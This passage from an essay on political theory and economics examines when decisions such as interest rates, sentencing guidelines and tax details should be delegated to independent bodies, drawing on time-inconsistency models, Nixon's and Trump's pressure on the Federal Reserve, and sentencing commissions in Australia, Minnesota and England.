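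Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, everyone would gain if the government let other firms copy it, but inventors who expected this would not bother inventing. AI developers who withdraw safety commitments may be giving in to a similar temptation.

Nobody in these examples is selfish or short-sighted. The government builds the dam because it cares about the people behind it. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers share society's agreed goals, and say their case against discretion does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) points out in *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

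Pettit's argument therefore doesn't cover this case. His second premise is that some motive, such as a wish to keep a seat, displaces the reasons citizens share. In the flood plain example, the government follows those reasons at every step and still gets a worse result than if it had been unable to change its mind. Replacing a biased politician with an impartial one would help with electoral boundaries, but not here. The argument needs a different premise, that some promises are useful only if the person who makes them can't easily take them back.

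### A promise of low inflation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out what the temptation to break a promise means for inflation. In models like theirs, firms and workers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and produce more. If inflation matches expectations, output stays at its normal level. The policymaker wants output above that level because taxes, among other things, discourage people from working as much as would be good for everyone.

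A common textbook version describes the policymaker's aim as keeping this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)², where y = π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation, measured from the ideal rate, and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The variable y is output above normal, and k is the value of y the policymaker would like. The weight λ is how much output matters compared with inflation. Suppose λ is 0.5 and k is 4.

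If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the government keeps its word, output stays normal and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4.

But after people have agreed on wages, the government can do better by breaking its promise. With expectations fixed, the inflation rate that minimises the loss is π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). If people expect zero inflation, this rate is 1.33. Output rises by the same amount, and the loss falls to 2.67.

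Workers and firms can foresee this. If they expect inflation of 1.33, the government's best choice becomes 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it becomes 1.93. Expectations settle only when people expect what the government will choose, which happens at π = λk = 2. Inflation then surprises no one, so output is back to normal, and the loss is ½ × 2² + 4 = 6.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
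|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a promise that people believe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The government breaks a promise that people believe | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A government that nobody believes produces two points of inflation and gains no output from it.

Reputation may solve the problem without any new institution. In the example, breaking the promise reduces this year's loss by 1.33, but if people then distrust the government for a year, next year's loss is 6 instead of 4. A government that gives next year's losses at least two-thirds the weight of this year's will therefore keep its word. In Barro and Gordon's own version, each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and reputation can support fairly low inflation but generally not the ideal rate. In both versions, reputation has less effect on a government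 that cares less about the future, and a government that may lose an election in six months has reason to care less.

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one. They suggested that Congress might pass monetary rules that took effect only after two years, a delay that would work like Andrea's twenty-four hours' notice. They did not propose an independent central bank, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the central bank reforms that many countries made from the early 1990s had their roots in this research.

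### A stricter banker

A fixed rule works badly when something unforeseen happens. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested giving the decision to a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

Suppose this delegate's λ is 0.1 rather than 0.5. People expect inflation of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and that is what he chooses. Output is normal, as before. By society's weights the loss is ½ × 0.4² + 4 = 4.08, almost as low as when the promise is kept. People believe the delegate because they know he has little wish to surprise them, so he doesn't have to be wiser or more honest than the government.

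Rogoff concludes that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and so still cares somewhat about output. Suppose an oil shortage cuts output by 3 after people have agreed on wages. A policymaker who weighs inflation and output as society does would allow some extra inflation to limit the fall, leaving output 2 below normal. Rogoff's delegate would leave it 2.7 below. If such shocks are large, the deeper recessions may do more harm than the lower inflation prevents.

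This solution should make a republican uneasy, because Pettit wants officials to act for reasons that citizens share, whereas Rogoff picks a banker because the banker's priorities differ from theirs. Citizens might still have a shared reason to appoint him, just as Andrea might choose a strict friend to keep her keys. But in the oil shortage, the people who lose their jobs because the banker is strict may be the ones who would have preferred a different banker.

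A well-designed mandate could avoid some of this. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes a bank that weighs inflation and output just as society does but aims for lower inflation than society wants. In the example, people know the bank will overshoot by 2, so the legislature sets a target of −2 and gets zero on average. After the oil shortage, output falls by 2 rather than 2.7. The result assumes one year's unemployment does not carry over into the next. A legislature might also struggle to explain why it set a target of −2 when it wanted zero inflation.

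Under a simpler mandate, the bank would not aim for output above normal. That makes k zero for the bank, so inflation is zero too. An elected government could adopt the same goal, but people would have little reason to believe the government while it still wanted the extra output.

Economists distinguish between a central bank that sets its own goals and one that only chooses how to reach them. New Zealand's, for example, received a precise inflation goal in a contract with the government and was free to choose its methods. This kind of arrangement partly answers Waldron's objection, but it works only if the government can't dismiss the banker or rewrite the contract as soon as either becomes inconvenient.

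### Nixon and the 1972 election

Electoral self-interest makes the problem worse. Suppose the government cares twice as much about output as society does in an election year, so that its λ is 1. If people still expect inflation of 2, it will choose 3, and output will rise to 1 above normal just before the vote. But election dates are public, so people can anticipate this. If they do, they expect inflation of 4, the government chooses 4, and there is no boom. The loss by society's weights is then 12, twice what it was under a well-meaning government that nobody believed.

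Richard Nixon seems to have wanted such a boom. As vice-president, he narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election when the economy was weak, and he blamed President Eisenhower for failing to stimulate it. In 1970 he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chair of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped that "independently" Burns would conclude "that my views are the ones that should be followed".

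Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, collects the evidence of what happened next. Nixon met or spoke to Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Burns wrote in his private diary that "the President will do anything to be reelected". In February 1972 Nixon told an adviser that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come round. Later that day, in a conversation he secretly recorded, he told Burns he did not care what the Fed did in April. Monetary policy takes months to work, so the Fed's actions before then could hurt him in the November election.

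It is harder to prove that Burns gave in, and Drechsel admits that the diary contains no "smoking gun". But the Fed cut rates in the last quarter of 1971 by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions warranted, according to an earlier estimate by Christina and David Romer. Burns's colleagues also thought policy was too loose. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee were for tighter policy, while 12 of the 17 after it were for easier policy. The economist Robert Hetzel suggests instead that Burns saw less danger in low interest rates because he blamed inflation on causes such as union power. Burns may have held this view and also wanted to help his friend.

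### What the pressure cost

Drechsel also tries to measure the effects of political pressure. He went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton only six. These counts alone do not measure pressure, since a president may call the Fed for advice in a recession.

Drechsel separates the two with a statistical model of how contacts with the Fed, interest rates, prices, output and government finances move together from quarter to quarter. He defines political pressure as a disturbance that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also assumes that such pressure explains most of the surge in contacts in late 1971. The model then estimates when similar disturbances happened and what followed them.

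Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon had 34 contacts with Burns in six months. Drechsel scales the 4% effect to half that number, 17, and estimates that this much pressure would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so pressure was far from the only cause. Drechsel finds no clear gain in output or employment.

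Drechsel assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so part of this result is built into the method. He finds that the rise continues and grows after that. His estimates are also uncertain. The 68% interval for prices lies wholly above zero at only some horizons, and the range for output is so wide that it includes a boom. The results depend heavily on a single episode, although Drechsel gets similar results when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

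He also finds that pressure on the Fed raises expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does. This fits the model, in which a boom depends on surprise. When a president publicly pressures the Fed, people have a reason to expect inflation before it arrives and can build it into their wages and prices.

### Comparing central banks

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries and compared the scores with economic results. From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, whose banks scored highest, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks scored near the bottom. But independence made little visible difference to the average level or variability of growth and unemployment.

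In the model, discretion brings inflation without extra output, so taking it away should lower inflation without reducing average output. Rogoff's strict banker should also make output and employment less stable, but Alesina and Summers found little sign of that.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, but a 2010 meta-analysis of 59 studies by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan also linked central bank independence to lower inflation. The link held after they allowed for signs that journals had favoured striking results. More recently, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez examined up to 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, especially in more democratic countries.

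The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists several reasons for caution about such comparisons. Scoring a central bank's legal independence involves judgment. Some samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, and a country that ties its currency to another's largely takes on that country's inflation, however independent its central bank is by law. Independence may also be only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the underlying one.

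The economist Adam Posen made this last objection in the 1990s. He argued that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and that a country where they have political influence will get both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without Germany's opponents of inflation would not get the same low inflation.

Drechsel's work partly answers Posen, because he studies changes within one country, where the financial industry's influence did not collapse in the autumn of 1971 and recover after the election. Even if Posen is right, independence could still have an effect, since people who dislike inflation may need an independent bank to keep it low. But Posen's argument suggests that a law will not protect a central bank for long if nobody powerful will defend it. The evidence that independence lowers inflation is fairly good,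 though much of it is correlational. The evidence on how much a change in the law achieves by itself is weaker.

### Borrowers and savers

The philosophers Peter Dietsch and Jens van 't Klooster object that central banks' decisions redistribute income and wealth, so governments should not treat them as merely technical. A one-point rise in interest rates costs a family with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage about £2,000 a year, and someone with £200,000 in savings gains about as much. If the rise causes a recession, people with insecure jobs usually lose them first. Central banks have also bought large quantities of bonds since the 2008 financial crisis, which tends to raise the prices of shares and houses and so favours people who already own them.

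Defenders of independence can reply that high inflation redistributes too, from savers to borrowers and from people whose pay lags behind prices to people whose pay keeps up. A politician who set interest rates would have to choose between these groups, and might favor the ones that voted for her. Elected governments can also compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, which central banks don't control.

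This answer works better for ordinary rate changes than for large bond purchases. Rates go up and down, so a family may lose in one year and gain in another, and the bank can point to a target that somebody else set. By Pettit's tough-luck test, a borrower can regard a rate rise as bad luck if the bank was following a goal that citizens share equally in controlling. But an inflation target may not determine whose bonds the bank should buy, or how much inequality it should accept in return for a faster recovery. The possibility of compensation also does little for people who never receive it.

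The oil shortage raises the objection in a milder form. Whoever sets interest rates must choose between more inflation and more unemployment, and λ represents a judgment about which matters more. Economists can estimate how many jobs a rate rise will eliminate, but they have no special authority to say how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for lower inflation. A legislature can put that judgment into the mandate, at least roughly, or require the bank to explain its own judgment in public and answer questions about it. If a new policy would have large and predictable effects on who owns what, elected politicians have a strong claim to approve it first.

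### Pressure on the Federal Reserve in 2026

President Trump has pressed for lower interest rates much more openly than Nixon did. The Fed cut rates six times between September 2024 and December 2025, and he still called for rates of 1% or lower, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). In 2025 he put Stephen Miran, one of his economic advisers, on the Fed's board. He also became the first president to try to dismiss a sitting governor, in this case Lisa Cook. Trump's choice for chair, Kevin Warsh, replaced Jerome Powell in May 2026.

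Trump's appointments have not yet brought him the rates he wants. Miran voted for easier policy at all six meetings he attended, and another official joined him only once, according to Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed*. Trump said soon after Warsh took office that rates would fall "very quickly", but the Fed left them unchanged in June. Warsh told Democratic lawmakers in July that he would protect the Fed's independence, according to IANS's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026). In September, less than two months before the midterm elections, the Fed raised rates. Trump said he did not blame Warsh for the decision but that Warsh should have voted against it.

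The Fed held rates at 3.75% to 4% in October. By early December inflation was reportedly 3.7%, above the Fed's 2% target, partly because the Iran war had raised energy prices. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Fed was likely to raise rates again the following week, while Trump was still asking for a cut.

The same report says that high living costs contributed to the Republicans' loss of Congress in November. Inflation can hurt politicians as well as help them, since voters may punish them if it arrives before an election. Trump may also sincerely believe that rates could fall safely.

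The Fed's structure has helped protect it so far. A chair needs the votes of colleagues he did not choose, and several of them have terms that outlast a president's. Powell stayed on the board after his time as chair ended, saying he hoped the executive branch would go back to respecting the law and letting the Fed do its work. Trump is one seat short of a majority on the seven-member board, and the Democrats won the Senate and can block new nominees. But some of this protection was luck, since Powell could have left and the Republicans could have kept the Senate.

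Private contact between the president and the chair is harder to check. Trump has repeatedly phoned Warsh for advice on Iran, AI and the economy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns*. On 3 December, Trump said Warsh had called him that morning to praise the economy. The Fed publishes Warsh's calendar of scheduled meetings, but the calendar has left out earlier calls that Trump later revealed. Powell, by contrast, disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed.

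A call doesn't prove there was pressure, and a chair who votes to raise rates after many calls has presumably resisted any there was. Drechsel's estimates cover only pressure that succeeds in lowering rates, so they don't measure the harm from calls the chair resists. But people deciding what wage to ask for or what interest to charge on a loan have to guess whether the Fed will keep resisting, and they can guess better if they know who has been calling.

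## Criminal sentencing and public anger

Criminal sentencing is the case Pettit develops most, although voters cannot judge a sentence against a numerical target as they can judge the Fed against its 2% inflation target. When an offender whom a court spared prison commits a horrific crime, politicians may compete to look tough. Pettit calls the result a "tyranny of the avengers", a phrase from Montesquieu.

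### One crime in ten thousand

If a state sentences leniently, someone a stricter state would have kept in prison will almost certainly commit a terrible crime eventually. Suppose a state gives community service to 5,000 offenders a year who would otherwise spend that year in prison, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of committing a terrible crime in that time. The chance of at least one such crime is about 39% in any single year and 99% over ten years.

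The policy may still be right. In 2019–20 an Australian prisoner cost more than A$330 a day, a figure that the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Victoria’s Prison Population 2004 to 2024* (2025) takes from the Productivity Commission, a government research body. Imprisoning all 5,000 people would therefore cost about A$600 million a year and prevent one terrible crime every two years. It would prevent some lesser crimes too, but spending the money on hospitals might save more lives.

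Nobody can name the patients those hospitals would save, but the murder victim has a name and a family. Stricter states face the same attack because they also release most prisoners eventually. However long sentences are, a politician can point to a released prisoner who killed someone and promise to be stricter.

In 1993 a man recently released on parole in California kidnapped and murdered twelve-year-old Polly Klaas. A "three strikes" bill had stalled in the state legislature earlier that year, but it became law in March 1994. Someone with two serious or violent convictions could now get 25 years to life for any third felony, including some thefts. Voters endorsed the law that November. They eventually changed their minds, as Madison would have expected, but did not narrow the law until 2012.

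Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon tested a similar mechanism on elected judges in a 2004 article. They reasoned that voters notice sentences that are too light more often than sentences that are too heavy, and may judge a whole career by one publicised case. In 22,095 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s, judges gave harsher sentences as their re-election approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 extra years of imprisonment to this effect. This is good evidence that elections change sentences, but it doesn't prove that the longer sentences were worse, since the same judges might have been too lenient when voters were paying less attention.

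### New South Wales and Victoria

Pettit's claim that New South Wales imprisoned people at twice Victoria's rate was roughly right in 2001 and still is.

| Date | Prisoners per 100,000, New South Wales | Prisoners per 100,000, Victoria | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 67.4 | 45.6 | 1.5 |
| 1990 | 91.2 | 52.4 | 1.7 |
| 1999–2000 | 172 | 74 | 2.3 |
| 2009 | 204 | 104 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 194.0 | 107.6 | 1.8 |

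The rates for 1980 and 1990 come from Babb's *Imprisonment rates in NSW and Victoria* (1992) and are based on the whole population. The later rates are based on adults only, so the ratios are better than the rates for comparing years. The third row combines Victoria's figure for June 1999, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Crime and Justice News, Oct 2000* (2000), with the New South Wales figure for June 2000, from the Bureau's *Year Book Australia, 2002* (2002). The 2024 figures are from the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Australia's Imprisonment Rates*.

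Pettit's explanation is less certain than his figures. New South Wales already had a higher imprisonment rate than Victoria in 1980, and Babb found that the main reason for the gap in 1990 was that more people in New South Wales came before the courts. In *Why does NSW have a higher imprisonment rate than Victoria?*, Weatherburn, Grech and Holmes examined figures for 2008–09. Courts in New South Wales did imprison a larger share of the people they convicted, 7.5% compared with 5.4% in Victoria. But the state also brought 26% more people to court per head and held two and a half times as many per head on remand (in prison awaiting trial or sentence). Prisoners in Victoria could expect to serve slightly longer.

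A sentencing commission could not have closed most of this gap. It has no say in how many drunk drivers the police charge, for example, and New South Wales took nearly four times as many to court as Victoria did. A later article, *Interjurisdictional differences in Australian imprisonment rates*, also concluded that fewer people enter prison in Victoria mainly because fewer appear in court.

Victoria's own history supports Pettit better. Its prison population grew by 62% between 2004 and 2024, while recorded offenders per head fell. According to the Sentencing Advisory Council, almost all the growth came in the seven years to 2018–19. In 2012 a man on parole raped and murdered Jill Meagher in Melbourne, and the next year parliament made public protection the overriding consideration in parole decisions. In January 2017 a man on bail drove into pedestrians in Bourke Street, killing six. Parliament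 tightened the bail laws that year and again in 2018. The number of people on remand rose from 649 in 2005 to 3,185 in 2021.

Public anger was probably not the only reason the prison population grew. Police also recorded many more assaults within families, and some of those cases would have led to prison under any law. The prison population then fell during the pandemic and kept falling until 2024, and the Sentencing Advisory Council found that offending rates did not rise as a result. The Kyabram Free Press' *Remanding prisoners in custody risks future offending* reported that the number of prisoners had since grown again, from 5,915 in June 2024 to 6,614 in August 2025. About Time, a newspaper for prisoners, blames new bail laws for increasing the number of Indigenous prisoners by nearly a quarter in the year to May 2026.

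Throughout these years, Victoria had a body somewhat like the one Pettit wanted. The Sentencing Advisory Council dates from 2004, and its members include lawyers, an academic, a police officer and representatives of victims. It publishes statistics, gauges public opinion and advises the government, but it cannot bind judges or stop a bill. In 2018 parliament introduced "standard sentences" for certain serious crimes. The council's *Sentencing Reform Drives Longer Prison Sentences for Serious Crimes in Victoria* (2026) found that the change was partly why prison terms for some of these crimes had lengthened.

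### Two commissions with more power

Minnesota's legislature created a sentencing commission in 1978, and its guidelines took effect in 1980. The commission includes judges, a prosecutor, a public defender, the head of the prison system, police and probation officers, and members of the public. The guidelines are mainly a grid. The rows rank crimes by seriousness, the columns rank offenders by criminal record, and each box gives the recommended sentence for that combination. A line across the grid separates the boxes that call for prison from those that usually call for probation.

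A Minnesota judge may depart from the sentencing grid only for "substantial and compelling" reasons, which she must state, and either side can appeal. Since a US Supreme Court ruling in 2004, a jury has usually had to find the facts that justify a sentence above the recommended range. The sentencing commission sends changes to the grid to the legislature in January, and they take effect in August unless the legislature passes a law to stop them.

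The Sentencing Council has written sentencing guidelines for England and Wales since 2010. Eight of its fourteen members are judges or magistrates. The Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, appoints these eight with the agreement of the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. The Lord Chancellor appoints the other six after consulting the Lord Chief Justice, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Consultation on sentencing guidelines begins* (2026). For each offence, the guidelines set ranges of sentences that depend on the harm done and how far the offender was to blame. Judges must follow the guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, but the ranges are wide.

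Parliament can overrule any guideline by passing a law. In 2026 it created a presumption that courts should suspend prison sentences of a year or less, and the Sentencing Council had to amend its guidelines to match (Sentencing Council, *Amendments to sentencing guidelines following the Sentencing Act 2026*, 2026).

### Whether commissions slow prison growth

In a 1995 article, Thomas Marvell compared prison growth in American states with and without sentencing guidelines. In six of the nine states he studied that had guidelines, the legislature had told the guidelines' drafters to consider prison capacity, and the prison population in those six grew comparatively slowly. Sean Nicholson-Crotty similarly found in 2004 that binding guidelines were associated with less imprisonment if they took account of prison capacity, and with more if they did not.

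The instruction about prison capacity may therefore matter more than the commission's independence. A commission limited to a fixed number of cells can lengthen sentences for robbery only by shortening them for other crimes. Politicians can call for longer sentences after a murder without saying which prisoners they would release to make room.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of guidelines from the attitudes of the states that chose them. A legislature that tells a commission to watch prison numbers may already want fewer prisoners, and Minnesota had one of the lowest imprisonment rates in the country before its guidelines began.

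Prison populations can also grow rapidly under a sentencing commission. The federal commission's guidelines took effect in 1987, and the number of federal prisoners had more than quadrupled by 2013. Congress had set long minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and the commission built its guidelines around them. In 1995 the commission proposed to end the much harsher treatment of crack cocaine than of powder cocaine, but Congress and President Clinton blocked the change.

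Public anger also influenced sentencing in Minnesota, through the commission's mandate. After several women were murdered in Minneapolis in the late 1980s, the legislature told the commission to make public safety its main consideration, and the commission sharply raised sentences for violent crime. On balance, the studies suggest that a commission can slow prison growth if its mandate requires it to consider the cost of imprisonment, but these studies are older and fewer than those of electoral districts.

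### The Sentencing Council dispute

The Sentencing Council's most serious conflict with politicians began over pre-sentence reports. A judge may ask a probation officer for a report on an offender's background and the risk he poses before choosing between prison and a community sentence. In March 2025 the Council published a guideline on when judges should normally request one. It listed several groups of offenders, including women, young adults, carers, and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

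Robert Jenrick, the Conservative justice spokesman, called this "two-tier justice". Shabana Mahmood, the Labour Lord Chancellor, also objected and asked the Council to think again. Its chair, Lord Justice William Davis, at first refused, arguing that a report gives the judge information and does not decide the sentence. The Council suspended the guideline on 31 March, the day before it was due to take effect, because the government was about to introduce a bill against it. The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act became law that June. It prevents guidelines from tying these reports to personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background.

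Ministers then sought a more general power over guidelines. Mahmood introduced a sentencing bill in September 2025, and it became law on 22 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Act 2026*. Under section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026*, in force since 22 March, the Council needs the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice to issue a guideline. Either may refuse only if they consider it necessary "to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system", and must give Parliament their reasons.

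According to the encyclopedia article *Sentencing Act 2026*, the government called this "democratic oversight", while the Institute for Government, a think tank, said it undermined the Council's independence. In June 2026 the Council began consulting on further changes to align its guidelines with the Act. It will need both consents to issue them.

No horrific crime set off this dispute, and both sides had reasons that citizens share. Jenrick and Mahmood could appeal to equal treatment, and the Council could reply that minorities sometimes receive harsher sentences and that better information might help judges avoid this. Waldron's point about honest disagreement therefore fits the dispute better than Pettit's account of passion, although an opposition attack pushed the government to act quickly.

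The new veto is harder to defend than the 2025 Act. In 2025 ministers had to pass a law to impose their view, and Parliament could debate it. Now a single minister can stop a guideline before it takes effect. Having to give reasons will discourage some refusals, but the test for refusing is a problem. A newspaper campaign against a guideline can damage public confidence in the courts, and a minister could then cite the campaign as the reason for blocking the guideline.

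The rest of the Act complicates Pettit's view that a commission is the only hope. Prisons were running out of space, and the Act made many sentences more lenient. The Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that the Act drew on a review chaired by David Gauke, a former Conservative justice secretary. Elected politicians can evidently stop competing to promise harsher sentences when prisons are full, though here a Labour government could share the blame with an independent review led by a former opponent.

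### Public participation in Washington State

Pettit assumes that more popular influence usually means harsher punishment. The sociologist Vanessa Barker challenges this in *The Politics of Imprisonment* (2009), which compares how California, New York and Washington State responded to rising crime in the late twentieth century. She chose states with different ways of governing.

California fits Pettit's account. Its politics was polarised, and campaigners used ballot measures to demand harsh punishment. In Washington State, officials and citizens discussed crime at public meetings, and the state tended to keep prison for more serious offenders. New York, which left much more to officials and experts, was harsh in some areas, notably drugs, and milder in others. Barker concludes that public participation can lead to milder punishment when people have to listen to one another and compromise.

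Three states are too few to establish a general rule, and Washington is an ambiguous example. It set up a sentencing commission in 1981, so the commission may deserve some of the credit. Its voters also approved a three-strikes law by a large majority in 1993, before California had one. New York's harsh drug laws came from an elected governor, Nelson Rockefeller, rather than an arm's-length body.

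Even so, Barker's comparison weakens the case for keeping the public at a distance. Pettit could accept much of it, because he wants ordinary people on his commission and recommends deliberative polls for other decisions. But the comparison suggests that how people take part matters more than how far they are from the decision.

### When anger is reasonable

Many people would deny that anger at a crime is a distortion. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment and indignation are part of treating others as responsible for what they do. Someone furious that a rapist avoided prison may have the statistics right and still think that he deserves prison, and that the court has told his victim that what happened to her was minor. That judgment would not and should not change after she has had a year to calm down.

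Pettit's proposed commission would have trouble taking seriously someone who argues from what offenders deserve, because it would judge sentences by their costs and benefits. Pettit and the criminologist John Braithwaite had already rejected desert as the basis of punishment in *Not Just Deserts* (1990).

A different mandate could meet part of this objection. Guidelines can give desert a central place, as Minnesota's do when they rank crimes by seriousness. Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban found in 2007 that people ranked a range of described crimes in very nearly the same order. A commission could start from this order and still refuse to rewrite it after one terrible case. If the case showed that the recommended sentence was too low, the commission could raise it for everyone who commits the same crime, including offenders the public never hears about.

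People's considered judgments may also be milder than their general complaints. In a study published in 2011, Kate Warner and colleagues surveyed jurors from 138 trials in Tasmania. More than half suggested a more lenient sentence than the judge later imposed. After being told the usual range of sentences for the crime, 90% thought the judge's sentence was appropriate. Jurors who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, but these jurors had heard the evidence and seen the offender. Guidelines that follow judgments like theirs would better respect public opinion about what offenders deserve than a law passed soon after a murder.

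Two people may agree that murder is worse than robbery and robbery worse than burglary, yet one may want every sentence to be twice as long. Political parties compete over how severe sentences should be, and no expert can say which party is right. A legislature could settle the question openly by deciding how many prison places to pay for, and let a commission divide them among offenders according to the seriousness of their crimes and the risk they pose. The legislature could still give in to public anger by building more prisons, but voters would see how much it was spending.

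Pettit's case is weaker for sentencing than for electoral boundaries. A boundary commission loses nothing by ignoring a legislator's wish to keep her seat, because that is never a good reason to move a boundary. But public anger about a lenient sentence is sometimes a good reason to change the guidelines, so a sentencing commission that ignored all of it would make mistakes of its own.

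## Which decisions qualify, and how independence is built

Legislators have some temptation to misuse almost every power they hold. If temptation alone justified taking a decision away from them, they would have little left to decide. Several writers have proposed stricter tests, though none asks quite the same question as Pettit.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that expertise alone does not justify independence. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* lists the seven conditions he sets instead.

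A decision qualifies for delegation to an independent body only if the legislature can specify the body's goal. People's preferences about that goal should be fairly stable, the harm at stake should be large, and governments should have trouble making credible promises about it. The body's tools should work reliably, and outside experts should be able to judge how well it uses them. It should not have to make big choices about society's values, who gains and who loses, or who holds political power. The legislature must be able to oversee the body, and the body's members must care enough about public esteem to stick to the goal when that is unpopular.

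Tucker admits that most of government has trouble making believable promises. A minister who promises a rail company ten years of subsidies may regret it after two. The conditions about values and distribution therefore exclude many decisions that would otherwise qualify. Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy, since almost nobody wants banks to collapse, but people disagree about how much prosperity to give up for cleaner air.

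These conditions suit central banks better than electoral commissions. A commission seems to fail them because its map affects who holds political power. Maps drawn by legislators have the same effect, and legislators have a stake in the result. Tucker also accepts that the need for fair adjudication can justify independence, but not a power to issue rules. A boundary commission is close to an adjudicator only if the legislature has already ranked the criteria it must apply.

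Tucker would also deny an independent agency the power to create or frame criminal laws. Sentencing guidelines don't create crimes, but a commission that decides how severe punishment should be comes close to this limit. A commission that only divides a fixed number of prison places among offenders stays further from it.

### What politicians and technocrats want

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini compared the incentives of politicians and technocrats in two papers, from 2007 and 2008. In their model, results depend on an official's ability and effort, and nobody knows his ability in advance. A politician wants to be re-elected, so she needs better results than voters would expect from a rival. A technocrat wants a reputation for ability among his peers, so he wants his results to be as good as possible.

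Suppose extra effort improves results by one point and ability follows a bell curve. If differences in ability typically move results by 5 points, the effort raises a politician's chance of re-election by about 8 percentage points. If they typically move results by 20, the effort adds only about 2 percentage points, because a gifted politician will probably win anyway and an inept one will probably lose. The extra point improves a technocrat's reputation in both cases. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that technocrats do better at technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort and is hard to judge.

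They also favour technocrats where governments struggle to keep promises or a lobby has a large stake. They favour politicians where the public may change its mind, where one policy has to fit with others, or where the losers need compensation. For example, an elected government that closes a coal mine can also pay to retrain the miners, which a mining regulator usually can't do.

This is a theory about incentives and doesn't show that technocrats perform better. Tucker adds that the incentives work only if the mandate defines the job and society honours people for doing it well. If a profession shares a mistaken belief, a technocrat who wants his colleagues' respect has a reason to act on that belief.

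### Efficiency and redistribution

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who studied European regulation, argued in 1996 that independent bodies can legitimately pursue policies that make society as a whole better off, and that governments often need such bodies to make their promises credible. But he thought that only elected politicians could legitimately take from one group to give to another.

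Few policies fall clearly on one side of this line. Pettit's airport would bring more benefits than costs, but the households nearby would lose unless somebody compensated them. Tucker's version is easier to apply because it rules out big distributive choices rather than every decision that leaves someone worse off.

### Blinder's tax authority

In a 1997 article, Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and recent vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, asked whether American government was too political. He gave three reasons for keeping politicians away from interest rates: the subject is technical, the effects take a long time to appear, and the pain comes before the benefit. He thought much the same was true of taxes. Congress might decide the broad questions, such as how much to raise and how much of it the rich should pay, and let an independent authority work out the details.

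Tax policy also has a commitment problem, since a government may promise low taxes on new factories and raise them once the factories are built. Lobbies fight for exemptions that most voters never hear about. If these reasons were enough to take a decision away from legislators, an independent body could take over much of what elected governments do. Yet, as Blinder wrote in a later book that Money and Banking quotes, "everyone leaves tax policy in the hands of elected officials".

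Tucker and Majone would leave tax policy with legislators, because taxes determine who pays for government. Blinder's division of labour tries to meet this objection, but the details left to the authority also affect who pays. Suppose two people each have an income of $40,000, one from nursing and the other from dividends, and the government wants a total of $8,000 from them. The authority could take 10% of each income, or 20% of the nurse's wages and nothing from the dividends. Both taxes raise the same amount from the same income group. Congress could add an instruction about wages and dividends, but it would then need others about homeowners and tenants, or parents and childless people, and would end up writing much of the tax code itself.

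Some narrower tax decisions qualify. A president could use tax audits to harass his opponents, and since 1998 American law has barred him from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer. An independent office can also estimate how much a proposed tax would raise, because it can later check its estimate against the receipts and legislators can still vote as they like.

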